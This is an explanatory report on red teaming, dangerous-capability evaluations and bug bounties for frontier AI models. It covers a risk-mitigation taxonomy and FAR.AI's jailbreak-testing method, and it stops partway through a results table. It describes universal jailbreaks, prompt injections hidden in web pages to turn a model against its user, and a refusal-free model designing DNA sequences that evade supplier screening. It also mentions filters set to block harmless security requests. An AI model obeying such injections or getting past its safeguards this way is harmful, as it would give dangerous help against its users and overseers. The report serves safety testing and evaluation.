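# Red teaming, dangerous-capability evaluations and bug bounties as testing and auditing controls for AI models

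## What are red teaming, dangerous-capability evaluations and bug bounties?

Red teaming, dangerous-capability evaluations and bug bounties are three ways of testing an artificial intelligence (AI) model for serious flaws and hazards. In red teaming, people or machines act as adversaries and look for ways to make a system fail or to misuse it. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers measure whether a model can do things that could cause severe harm, such as carry out a cyberattack. A bug bounty is a standing or time-limited offer to pay outsiders who report flaws that qualify under published rules. Developers, government institutes and independent researchers run these tests mainly on the most capable models.

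### Models, safeguards and jailbreaks

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A general-purpose model can write code, answer questions about chemistry and summarise a contract, whereas a narrow model might only rank search results. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis with contributions from over 100 experts, uses the term "frontier model" in nearly the same sense. The breadth of these models makes them hard to test, because developers cannot foresee every use that people will find for them and some abilities emerge in training without anyone planning them.

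A safeguard is any measure that stops people from misusing a model's capabilities. Developers usually use several together. They train the model to refuse certain requests. They run filters, separate programs that read requests and answers and block the hazardous ones. They also check who holds an account and ban users who keep trying to misuse the model.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, covers widely accessible jailbreaks aimed at weapons-related and hacking requests. Some systems resisted the jailbreak families tested, while others had numerous vulnerabilities. Results varied between subject areas as well as between companies.

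When developers release a model, they often publish a system card, a document that reports the model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes refusal rates, jailbreak tests, scores in biology and hacking, and summaries of work by outside testers. OpenAI wrote the card itself and amended it on three dates in the month of release, once to correct health scores after finding a misconfigured test.

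### What the testers ask

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) describes a red team exercise as a structured effort to find flaws in a plan, an organisation or a technical system, often by a dedicated team that adopts an attacker's mindset and methods. The team usually reports an attack that worked, what it produced and how to repeat it. With enough attempts, the team can also report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach their goal under stated conditions.

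"Red teaming" is a loose term. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025), which classifies all three practices under testing and auditing, found that different documents use it for different actions by different people. If a developer says it red-teamed a model, readers learn little unless they also know who attacked what, and for how long.

A dangerous-capability evaluation estimates what a model could do at its most capable. Testers use prompts, tools or further training to bring out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. They then compare its score with that of human experts, or with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer has said it will require stronger protections. OpenAI, for instance, gave GPT-6 Astra 322 questions about things going wrong in virology laboratories. The model scored 56 per cent, whereas 36 virologists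 had averaged 22 per cent. Another design, the uplift study, compares people who have the model with people who have only other resources, such as an internet search.

A bug bounty invites outsiders to find problems that a developer missed. Brundage and colleagues contrasted red teams, which use internal resources, with bounties, which give outside individuals a formal way to raise concerns. That distinction has since weakened because developers now hire external red teams too. Payment is a clearer difference, since developers pay a red team whether or not it finds anything but pay a bounty hunter only for a report that qualifies.

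### One model under all three

Suppose a developer is about to release a chatbot built on a new frontier model. The developer has trained the model to refuse to help make dangerous pathogens. A filter checks every question and answer for hazardous biology, and the developer can close the account of anyone who keeps asking for such help. OpenAI protects its models in broadly this way.

The capability evaluators go first. They switch off the filter and use a copy of the model that was never trained to refuse. They give it several hundred laboratory problems, which biologists with doctorates also attempt. The model outscores most of the biologists, so the developer now knows that it has a serious capability that needs safeguards. The score doesn't show whether a member of the public could access this capability through the finished chatbot, or whether good answers on paper would enable a novice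 to complete actual laboratory work.

The red team gets three weeks with the finished chatbot, including its filter and accounts. By the end, it has one jailbreak that draws partial answers to some of the forbidden questions, and a record of how it found the jailbreak, which the developer can work on. But the team can't report on attacks that none of its members thought of, and unless a biologist checks the answers, it may not know whether the chatbot gave real help or wrong answers that sounded confident.

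Then the developer offers a bounty to anyone who can get the chatbot to answer a set list of biology questions. A hobbyist with no link to the company wins it with an approach that the red team had not tried. The bounty misses whatever its rules leave out, so someone who finds a way to take over other users' accounts would earn nothing and might never report it. A month without reports could mean that the safeguard is strong or that few capable people looked. Brundage and colleagues warned that the community of bounty hunters might be too small to give strong assurance, and that some flaws are hard to find even when there is a reward.

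The developer has to read these findings together. A jailbreak that is an embarrassment in a model that knows little biology may be a hazard in one that outscores virologists. The size of the hazard depends on what an attacker needs. OpenAI is less concerned about a single answer that gets past one layer of defence, because it assumes that someone pursuing a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help across many steps while facing refusals, blocks and bans. OpenAI acknowledges that this is a hypothesis about attackers. It looks weakest for a universal jailbreak, which works on most or all harmful requests in a domain, because the attacker could reuse it at each step.

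### The model and the product

Customers use a system that combines a model with a chat window, filters, accounts and often tools such as web browsing. Testers may attack the model alone or the whole system, and the two kinds of test serve different needs.

Testing a model without its surrounding safeguards shows how well the model itself resists attack, because a good filter cannot mask weak refusal training. OpenAI measured GPT-6 Astra's resistance to jailbreaks this way and cautioned that the figures therefore cover only part of the model's protection in use. To learn what an attacker would face, testers need to attack the whole product. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account of work at Microsoft, treats this as central to red teaming, in which the team emulates real attacks on end-to-end systems and goes beyond safety benchmarks for the model alone.

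Products also have more places to attack than bare models do. A chatbot that browses the web may run into a prompt injection, instructions that someone has hidden in a page to turn the model against its user. Testing the same model without a real or simulated browsing tool will not expose that weakness. For open-weight models, however, the result for the bare model matters most. Anyone can download these models, and a person who runs one on a private machine can leave out the filters and has no account that the developer could ban.

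Two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, show how much depends on such details. OpenAI gives it a safety score of 0.943 out of 1 on severe biology prompts, based on the model's responses alone. *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, reports a refusal rate of 66 per cent on high-risk biology prompts, against over 90 per cent for the best models on that test. SecureBio ran its test after the model's limited release, and extra safeguards around a released model should, if anything, raise its figure, so the gap probably comes from the prompts and the scoring. The two organisations used different sets of prompts, and OpenAI counted safe responses while SecureBio counted refusals. A model can respond safely to some prompts without refusing them.

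### Ability and willingness

A model may refuse a task it is able to do, so a test score can understate its ability. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on biological know-how and set its threshold for concern at 80 per cent, the experts' consensus score. The model scored 63 per cent, but it had declined many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90 per cent. The model's real knowledge lies somewhere between those scores, and OpenAI cautiously judges it by the higher one.

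Testers can get round the problem by using a helpful-only model, a version without trained refusals. SecureBio tested such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it calls "railfree". One task was to design genetic sequences that get past the screening tools of commercial DNA suppliers. The railfree version set a new high score, using a known method that SecureBio considers inconvenient in practice. The version that OpenAI meant to launch refused the task outright. The high score indicates the danger if the safeguards fail or someone steals the model, while the refusal is evidence about the safeguards.

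Removing refusals does not always reveal more ability. On a test of predicting how mutations change a human protein's function, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version scored 0.35, both well below OpenAI's provisional threshold of 0.60. OpenAI still treats all its capability results as lower bounds, because better prompts, further training or longer runs might reveal more ability.

A model's abilities and safeguards can also change independently between releases. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reviewed OpenAI's system card for the successors to GPT-6 Astra. The new models' biology results had changed only slightly, and OpenAI still rated both "High" for biological and chemical capability. Their resistance to jailbreaks had declined, and OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse.

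### Where the practices came from

The US military formally used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). The red team modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union, and a blue team represented the United States. *Organization Matters* (2025) traces the practice's later spread to cybersecurity and business competition, where teams used it to challenge assumptions as well as to find weak points. Computer security already had a similar practice, penetration testing, in which authorised experts simulate attacks on a network or application so that its owner can fix weaknesses before real attackers exploit them. Red teaming places more emphasis on modelling a particular adversary and mapping what it could exploit.

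Bug bounties come from the software industry. They gave people who found a security flaw a legal, paid way to report it to the company, when they might otherwise have published or sold it.

Brundage and colleagues proposed in April 2020 that AI developers adopt red teaming and bug bounties. They were concerned that companies' published ethics principles were not binding and that outsiders had few ways to check whether developers followed them. They argued that red teams would find risks that developers fail to anticipate in their own systems. Some industry laboratories already had red teams, but methods were at an early stage, so the paper suggested a professional community that would work across organisations and share the cost with smaller ones. It also warned that if all red teams came to attack systems in the same way, they could create a false sense of security.

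The paper recommended pilot bounties for bias and safety problems in AI systems. People who noticed such problems had little incentive and no formal channel for reporting them, and some had turned to the press or social media. According to the paper, the model used for software bounties would probably not transfer neatly to AI. For example, a flaw in an AI system may have no ready fix, but the paper suggested that a developer might sometimes pay for the report anyway, because accurate documentation is useful to people who rely on the system.

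None of their ten recommendations concerned tests for dangerous capabilities. Such tests took some of their material from security training. OpenAI judged its models' hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, which are puzzles where the player must find hidden information or get past a defence. It retired the exercises once models scored too well for the results to be informative.

Red teaming became widely known in AI only after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Before then, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), few people in the field knew the term unless they had worked in the military or cybersecurity. Less than a year after the release, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. As the practice spread, the term broadened: *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that it often still refers to the model's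 security, but increasingly also covers deliberate attempts to provoke undesired or merely incorrect responses. By 2025, *Organization Matters* found that the boundaries between red teaming, algorithm auditing and content moderation were increasingly blurred.

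## Why are they classed as testing and auditing controls?

The AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy (Saeri et al., December 2025) classes red teaming, dangerous-capability evaluations and bug bounties as testing and auditing controls because each is a way of examining a system for risks. Saeri and colleagues wanted a common vocabulary because documents recommending safety measures used conflicting terms and had different gaps. The class helps people find related measures, but it groups tests with audits, which serve a different purpose. It also treats testing as a way to reduce risk, although a test reduces risk only if someone acts on the result.

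### Building the taxonomy

Saeri and colleagues extracted 831 mitigations from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025. They defined a mitigation as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk". The documents included the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, guidance on generative AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and a California bill that the governor vetoed.

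The researchers began with the mitigations from four documents and tried grouping them by stage of risk management, who acts, the risk addressed, the stage in a system's life, and whether the action targets the technical model or human behaviour. A combination of the last two fit the most mitigations. They then classified all the mitigations they had, revised the scheme to fit any left over, and tried it on a new document. After three rounds they had four categories and 23 subcategories, which covered 815 of the 831 mitigations.

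The 16 leftover items included broad conditions such as a safety culture. One item, which spans several subcategories, was an instruction to apply controls such as auditing, red teaming and staged release throughout a system's life.

The team had planned to have language models do much of this work. According to Saeri and colleagues' July 2025 draft report, the models missed some mitigations, merged others and occasionally made up new ones, so people checked the extractions and reviewed every classification.

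| Category | What it covers | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Governance and oversight | Leadership, risk management, rules for major decisions | 248 (30%) |
| 2. Technical and security | Engineering that secures a system or constrains a model | 101 (12%) |
| 3. Operational process | Testing, data, access, release, monitoring, incident response | 295 (36%) |
| 4. Transparency and accountability | Disclosure and outside scrutiny | 171 (21%) |
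| Unclassified | | 16 (2%) |

Testing and Auditing is subcategory 3.1, the first of six under operational process. Saeri and colleagues define it as "systematic internal and external evaluations that assess AI systems, infrastructure, and compliance processes". They say these evaluations are meant to identify risks, verify safety and ensure that performance meets standards. They list third-party audits, red teaming, penetration testing, dangerous-capability evaluations and bug bounty programmes as examples.

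The paper and the project's website use "mitigation" and "control" for the same thing. The paper calls its categories "mitigations" where it defines them and "controls" where it counts them. The website, in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?*, uses "controls" in the category names and "mitigations" in the text around them. The choice of word matters because accountants give "control" a narrower meaning that excludes audits.

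### What the counts show

Testing and Auditing is the largest subcategory, with 127 mitigations (15 per cent of the total) from 12 of the 13 documents. Risk management is second, with 125 from all 13.

These figures measure how often the documents recommend a measure, not how many companies use it. Saeri and colleagues did not assess whether the measures work, what they cost or how they interact. Model alignment, the effort to make a model follow human values and intentions, has only nine entries, but the team's draft report called it fundamentally important for catastrophic risks.

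The counts also depend on how finely each document divides its advice. A document that splits its advice on testing into ten items adds ten to the total, while one that gives the same advice in a paragraph may add only one. Two documents, NIST's guidance with 203 mitigations and a UK government paper with 170, account for 45 per cent of the database. The number of documents in each subcategory is probably a more reliable measure, and by that measure testing ranks second to risk management. Four other subcategories, including incident reporting and the security of models and infrastructure, are close behind, with 11 documents each. This suggests that testing is a standard recommendation, but it doesn't show that experts consider it the most valuable one.

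### Why the class is operational

Red teaming can involve writing attack software or training a second model to search for jailbreaks, so a reader might expect to find it in the technical category.

Red teaming falls outside the technical category because that category covers safeguards that secure a system or constrain what a model does. Refusal training and filters qualify because they change how the system responds to a request. A red-team exercise is a process that people organise, repeat and record, and it leaves the system unchanged. Saeri and colleagues include "validation" among the processes in their operational category. They also wanted to group measures that similar people carry out at a similar stage, which puts a testing team closer to the staff who monitor use or manage access than to the engineers who train the model.

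The researchers could instead have sorted controls by stage of risk management, with tests under identification and assessment, and filters under mitigation. They tried that arrangement and still think it could be useful. It separates learning about a risk from reducing it, a distinction that their final scheme hides.

### The neighbouring classes

The class has no clear boundary. Saeri and colleagues list risk management, model safety engineering and third-party access as conceptually similar to testing, and their examples for three other subcategories also resemble it.

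| Subcategory | Examples that resemble or depend on testing | How it differs from testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 Risk management | Risk assessments before release, independent risk assessments | Combines test results with other evidence on likelihood and harm |
| 1.5 Safety decision frameworks | If-then protocols, triggers for pausing release | Commits the developer in advance to a response |
| 2.3 Model safety engineering | Training against attacks, filters, "hierarchical auditing" | Changes or constrains the system |
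| 3.4 Staged deployment | Capability threshold assessments, checkpoints before release | Limits who gets access, and when |
| 3.5 Post-deployment monitoring | Automated misuse detection, assessments of changing capabilities | Follows real use |
| 4.5 Third-party system access | Third-party capability assessments, researcher access programmes | Gives outsiders the means to test |

Some activities fit two subcategories equally well. A dangerous-capability evaluation run by an outside laboratory is testing, but "third-party capability assessments" is also one of the examples under third-party access. A developer that counts its controls by subcategory could list the same work twice.

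Responding to a single jailbreak can involve all of these classes. Suppose a university researcher has early access to a chatbot through a developer's access programme (4.5). She finds a universal jailbreak for questions about pathogens and reports it (3.1). The developer's risk staff judge how likely an attacker is to find the same method and how much harm it could do (1.2). Company policy says that no model with a universal jailbreak in biology may go on general release (1.5), so the developer limits the chatbot to a small group of approved users (3.4). Engineers train the model on variants of the attack and adjust the filter (2.3). The researcher tries again and fails (3.1), and the developer releases the chatbot. Software then scans conversations for similar attempts (3.5).

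Only some of these steps change what an attacker can get. The restricted release keeps most attackers out, the retraining and the new filter block the method, and the monitoring may lead to a ban. The researcher's report made those steps possible, but the attacker would have faced the same chatbot as before if the risk staff had dismissed the report.

### A test needs someone to act on it

The taxonomy's definition of a mitigation requires an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk. A test by itself does neither, so these methods fit the definition awkwardly.

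An illustration with invented numbers shows how much depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose a model has one serious flaw. A red team has a probability of 0.8 of finding it. If the team finds it, the developer has a probability of 0.5 of acting on the report. If the developer acts, the fix removes 90 per cent of the flaw's risk. The expected reduction in risk is then:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36, or 36 per cent.

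The red team is good at finding flaws, yet almost two-thirds of the expected risk remains. A team certain to find the flaw would raise the risk reduction only to 45 per cent. Keeping the original team and raising the chance of action to 0.9 would raise it to about 65 per cent. In this case the developer would do better to spend extra money on following up reports than on finding more flaws. If nobody acted on the team's findings, the reduction would be zero however skilled the testers were.

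The sum assumes that nobody exploits the flaw before the fix arrives and that the fix introduces no new flaw. It also assumes that the developer acts by repairing the flaw, but the developer might instead cancel the release, which would remove nearly all the risk from public use of that model.

Whether a test counts as a mitigation therefore depends on the definition. Bengio and colleagues describe risk mitigation as choosing and implementing controls to reduce already identified risks. On that view, testing comes before mitigation and is not part of it. Gipiškis and colleagues, whose 2024 paper was one of the 13 source documents, use a broader definition. As Saeri and colleagues report it, a risk management measure is designed to lower risk, alone or in combination with other measures, and can include identifying the source of a risk.

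The broader definition suits the class better. Testing contributes to the 36 per cent reduction because engineers cannot repair a flaw that nobody has found. But the reduction results from the whole sequence of finding, acting and fixing, so a developer that credits it in full to both the red team and the repair counts it twice.

### Preventive, detective and corrective controls

Accountants have long separated these roles. The New Jersey Office of the State Comptroller's *Strengthening New Jersey Agencies* (2026) illustrates them with a purchase by a government agency. As a preventive control, a supervisor must approve the purchase before anyone places the order. As a detective control, accounting staff compare the order, the invoice and the record of what arrived before the agency pays. If the documents disagree, the steps staff take to fix the problem are a corrective control.

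In an AI company, refusal training and filters are mainly preventive controls, and retraining a model after someone reports a jailbreak is a corrective control. Red teaming and bug bounties seem to be detective controls. This classification has an apparent difficulty, because detective controls find problems that have already happened, while a red team often works before release, when no real attacker has used the system.

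A closer reading of the accounting rules mostly resolves this difficulty. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for the auditors of US listed companies. Under its standard *AS 2201*, a detective control aims to find errors or fraud that have already occurred and that could lead to a misstatement in the accounts. Such a control can therefore find an error before it leads to a misstatement. Similarly, a jailbreak in an unreleased model is an existing flaw that has not yet caused harm. Red teaming detects the flaw, and a repair can then prevent the harm.

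Dangerous-capability evaluations fit this category less well. A model's ability to solve hard virology problems is not an error, and its developer may have trained it to be good at biology. The developer mainly uses the result to judge how strong its other controls need to be. The evaluation is therefore closer to a risk assessment than to a detective control, although the taxonomy has a separate subcategory for risk management.

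The US Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) emphasises preventive controls for federal agencies. Applied to AI, the same priority would favour better safeguards over more tests if a developer had to choose. But the two are rarely separate choices, because the developer needs tests to find out whether its safeguards work.

### Are they audits?

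Accountants do not count audits as controls. The New Jersey Office of the State Comptroller says that internal audit is not one of the three types of control, and that its job is to judge independently whether controls exist where they should, are well designed and work in practice. The PCAOB similarly says that an outside auditor's procedures are not part of a company's internal control. By this convention, the phrase "testing and auditing controls" groups controls with the work of checking them.

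An audit of an AI developer is an independent check of the company's claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information. Most red-team exercises don't meet this definition. A company's own staff are not independent of it, and although outside experts may be, an open-ended search for flaws has no standard that a model could pass or fail. If a team reports that it broke a filter in nine days, for example, readers have to decide for themselves whether that is a good result.

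A bug bounty is even less like an audit. The hunters may have no ties to the developer, but the developer writes the rules and decides which reports qualify. Hunters are paid for finding individual flaws and have no duty to examine the whole system, and nobody has to give an opinion on whether the safeguards are adequate.

A dangerous-capability evaluation can come closer to an audit, because testers may compare the score with a capability threshold, which then serves as a standard. In many cases, though, the developer sets the threshold, runs the test and interprets the score, as OpenAI did with its biology questions for GPT-6 Astra.

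All three can still supply evidence for an audit. An auditor could repeat a reported jailbreak, read the red team's records and check whether engineers fixed what the team found. Under the PCAOB's accounting standard, auditors may not infer that a control works because they found no misstatements; they have to test the control directly. An AI auditor following the same rule could not approve a filter just because a bounty had brought in few reports, and would need to see how the filter performed against attacks. How much assurance such an audit gives depends on the auditor's access and independence.

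Not every classification groups red teaming with auditing. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) sorts mitigation strategies from AI ethics research, and it places red teaming with resistance to attacks and the reduction of false answers. It places algorithmic audits in another group, with impact assessments and supply-chain monitoring. This separates work on the model's behaviour from scrutiny of the organisation, but it also splits up activities that the same outside firm might carry out in one contract.

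The loose use of "red teaming" adds to the confusion. The documents that Saeri and colleagues studied differ even on how it is supposed to reduce risk. Engineers who attack a prototype to list needed repairs are running a detective control, while outside experts who attack a finished product to check a company's safety claim are doing something closer to an audit. Both would call their work red teaming, and the taxonomy gives both the same label. The New Jersey comptroller's office warns that organisations that treat controls and audits as interchangeable can end up with gaps in oversight. A developer could list only its own tests under "testing and auditing" and have no independent check.

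### A version drawn from incidents

The taxonomy's source documents mostly set out what organisations should do. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, looked at what organisations did after something went wrong. They collected 9,705 news articles about AI incidents from three public databases, including one run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

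GPT-5-mini, a language model, read each article and extracted any response it described. About 6,900 articles described a response. The model then drafted groupings from batches of 2,000 incidents, and the researchers compared these by hand with the MIT taxonomy. Where a grouping had no match, they created a new subcategory. The model then labelled the responses in each article with up to five subcategories.

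The researchers added four categories:

- corrective and restrictive actions, such as withdrawing a feature or pausing a launch
- legal, regulatory and enforcement actions, such as lawsuits and fines
- financial, economic and market controls, such as compensation
- avoidance and denial, where a company rejects responsibility or disputes the harm.

They also added incident investigation to the operational category, and training and support to the transparency category. In total, the list grew from 23 subcategories to 32.

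Popchanovska and colleagues report a 67 per cent expansion of the original coverage. This figure needs care because it is the number of labels the model assigned to new subcategories (9,629) divided by the number it assigned to old ones (14,365), rather than by the total of 23,994. New subcategories received 40 per cent of all labels, which is still a substantial share.

It is harder to say how far the labels can be trusted. The researchers checked 300 randomly chosen texts by hand and adjusted their instructions until they were satisfied, but they give no error rate. The share of labels in each category moved by only 1 to 3 per cent when they changed the instructions, but this consistency does not show that the labels were correct. The model also interpreted "mitigations" broadly. From one article about disturbing videos on YouTube Kids, it extracted nine, including the removal of more than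 50 channels and an apology.

Some of the additions also do not fit the original scheme well. Popchanovska and colleagues describe avoidance and denial as a way to limit liability rather than to reduce the harm, so it does not meet the MIT definition of a mitigation. Withdrawing a faulty system overlaps with incident response, where the MIT team already listed emergency shutdowns and rollbacks. Incident investigation includes vulnerability assessments and compliance audits, which would count as testing and auditing if they happened before an incident.

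The corrective category is still a useful addition for thinking about tests, because it contains the actions that give a finding practical effect. However, the incident data cannot show how often tests lead to such actions, because when a red team finds a flaw and the developer repairs it before release, there is usually no incident or news story.

### Limits and revisions

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not search systematically for documents or consult widely with experts, and that they left out non-English documents and measures for particular industries. Most of the 13 documents came from the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom. They also warn that grouping measures by how the documents describe them could reproduce confusions in the literature, and give the boundary of the testing and auditing category as an example.

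Their draft report suggested three ways to divide the class: by timing (before or after release), by tester (insiders or outsiders), and by subject (capabilities, compliance or effects on society). Dividing by timing would help least, since a developer may red-team the same model before and after release. Dividing by tester would keep a company's own tests from being mistaken for independent scrutiny. Dividing by subject would separate a biology evaluation from a check of company procedures, as most readers would expect.

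Many of the 831 entries also don't specify which risk they address. This omission is serious for testing, because a red team of biologists may reveal nothing about whether a model leaks personal data. The AI Risk Navigator is a tool that joins the project's databases. In April, *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) described a systematic mapping between risks and mitigations as still at the exploratory stage.

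The team planned to revise the taxonomy after a full systematic review, but no revised version appears to have come out. In August 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the wider project behind the taxonomy, still described it as "preliminary" and a "draft". Companies have begun to use it anyway. In MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us*, Ian Eisenberg of the AI governance company Credo AI says that the taxonomy informed how the firm organised its controls. Eisenberg was also the lead author of one of the 13 documents from which Saeri and colleagues built the taxonomy.

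## How is a frontier model red-teamed?

To red-team a frontier model, a team chooses a harm and a kind of attacker to imitate, decides what access the testers will have, and recruits them. The testers attack the model, and people or software grade its answers. The developer then ranks the findings, fixes what it can, and arranges another round of attacks. Outside groups can usually do only the steps through grading, because they cannot change a company's model. *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's July 2026 test of four leading models, documents those steps in unusual detail, including the mistakes its grading software made.

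### Setting up the exercise

The team starts by deciding what would count as a failure and who might try to cause it, which security specialists call a threat model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) divides a threat model for jailbreaking into three parts: the criteria for success, the range of harmful requests an attacker might make, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and information. Without a threat model, a team can collect many odd answers and still not know whether any of them would help someone do harm.

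FAR.AI focused on weapons and hacking, and prepared 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests with little legitimate use, which outside specialists reviewed. The other half openly stated a harmful aim. FAR.AI assumed an attacker who had a small budget, relied mostly on publicly available methods, and did not adjust an attack after seeing how the model responded.

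Testers then get access to the model, and how much they get varies between exercises. FAR.AI's testers used each developer's API, the paid connection through which other companies' software reaches a model, so they faced whatever safeguards the developer runs there. They gave the models no tools, so the results do not cover prompt injection. Gray Swan, a security company that runs red-teaming contests, uses models with their safeguards on for its public events. In its private events, vetted participants who have signed nondisclosure agreements sometimes attack models without safeguards, according to Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

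The choice of testers should depend on the harm being tested for. Few people are both skilled at getting round safeguards and knowledgeable about chemistry. The best performer in Gray Swan's original contests, for example, was a lawyer from Melbourne. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* warns that most red-teamers employed by developers know little about languages, cultures, law or ethics, and that most testing is in English. The work can also harm the testers, who may spend long periods reading disturbing material.

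### Attacking and grading

FAR.AI built its attacks from 67 components, most of them adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums. The components can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. FAR.AI's software assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 from components that tend to work, without tailoring the attacks to a particular model.

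Trying all 1,500 attacks with all 360 requests on four models would have taken more than two million conversations, so FAR.AI screened the attacks in stages. It first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If the attack worked on at least half of them, FAR.AI tried it on 24 new requests, and if it worked on at least half of those, on the domain's full set of 72. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75 per cent of the full set.

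There were too many answers for a team to read, so FAR.AI had a small language model, GPT-5.4-mini, score each one on whether it complied, whether it addressed the request, and how much of a prepared list of harmful content it contained. An answer counted as a jailbreak only if it passed on all three. Staff then labelled 600 answers by hand and rechecked those where they disagreed with GPT-5.4-mini. It had wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of the answers that were not jailbreaks and missed 23.6 per cent of those that were. Neither GPT-5.4-mini nor the staff checked whether the harmful answers were scientifically correct, so an answer counted as a jailbreak may be useless to an attacker.

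### Ranking, fixing and retesting

Developers need to decide which jailbreaks are most urgent. In 2026, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for hacking-related jailbreaks. It adds up four scores: how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

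A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 regardless of the other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had led a model to find the flaw before anyone else could, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because ordinary scanners detect Log4Shell.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has drafted a similar scale for use across companies. It is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the scale before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. A common scale would help outside testers, who now have little say in how a developer ranks their reports. FAR.AI's chief executive, Gleave, writes from experience in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure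 Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to reports but dispute their severity, set their own timetables and do not promise to act.

Engineers may fix a flaw by training the model on examples of the attack or by widening a filter. FAR.AI recommends several independent layers of defense, so that an attack that gets past one still has to get past the others. Wider filters can also block more harmless requests. Anthropic deliberately set the filters on its model Claude Fable 5 to block many harmless security requests, to leave a margin for error.

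The retest should include new attacks, since repeating old ones shows only that those attacks no longer work. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports tests of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with tools such as email. The agent ran on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known prompt injections much better than its predecessor had. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks specifically for this model, and the best of these succeeded 81 per cent of the time.

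### What an attack success rate measures

The meaning of an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. If each try has an independent probability *p* of success, the probability that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

An attack that works 1 per cent of the time has a 10 per cent chance of working at least once in ten tries, and a 63 per cent chance in a hundred.

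The formula applies to one attack on one task and can be badly wrong when used with an average across tasks. CAISI tried five malicious tasks on its agent and found an average success rate of 57 per cent, which rose to 80 per cent with 25 tries at each task. Putting 57 per cent into the formula would have predicted near-certain success. Success rates varied widely between tasks, and repetition helps little on a task where the attack almost never works.

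Developers report these rates in different ways. VentureBeat found in mid-2026 that Anthropic gave rates for 1, 10 and 100 tries on one prompt-injection benchmark, while OpenAI gave a single score on its own test. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such comparisons to a medical trial that compares three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another.

Independent testers can avoid this problem by giving every model the same number of tries. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched on 1 December 2026, allows 15 attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attacks succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 per cent of the time against an open-weight Nvidia model. Gray Swan developed some of the tracker's other benchmarks with Nvidia, but Gray Swan (2026) states that it pays for its public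 evaluations itself and keeps editorial control.

The grader matters as well. With the error rates that FAR.AI measured, the reported rate would differ from the true one as follows:

| True success rate | Rate the grader would report |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 9.7% |
| 50% | 39.4% |
| 100% | 76.4% |

Most reported successes against a well-defended model would be false alarms. To filter these out, Franco (2026) had three other models re-judge every apparent success in an automated campaign against Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and counted only those that a majority confirmed.

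For a weak model, the grader would report too few successes. On the figures in the bottom row of the table, a jailbreak that worked every time would only just clear FAR.AI's own 75 per cent bar. In biology, where the grader missed a third of real jailbreaks, a perfect jailbreak would score about 67 per cent on average and usually fail. This calculation assumes that the grader misses all kinds of attack equally often, which may be wrong. FAR.AI's random attacks produced no universal jailbreak in biology on any of the four models, and the grader may be part of the reason. The hand-built attacks did clear the bar in biology ten times on an older model, Grok 4.3.

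### What FAR.AI found

The four models fell into two groups. *AI Security Leaderboard* gives these counts of universal jailbreaks, each of which worked in at least one domain:

| Model (developer) | Random attacks (of 1,000) | Expert-guided attacks (of 500) | Total | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
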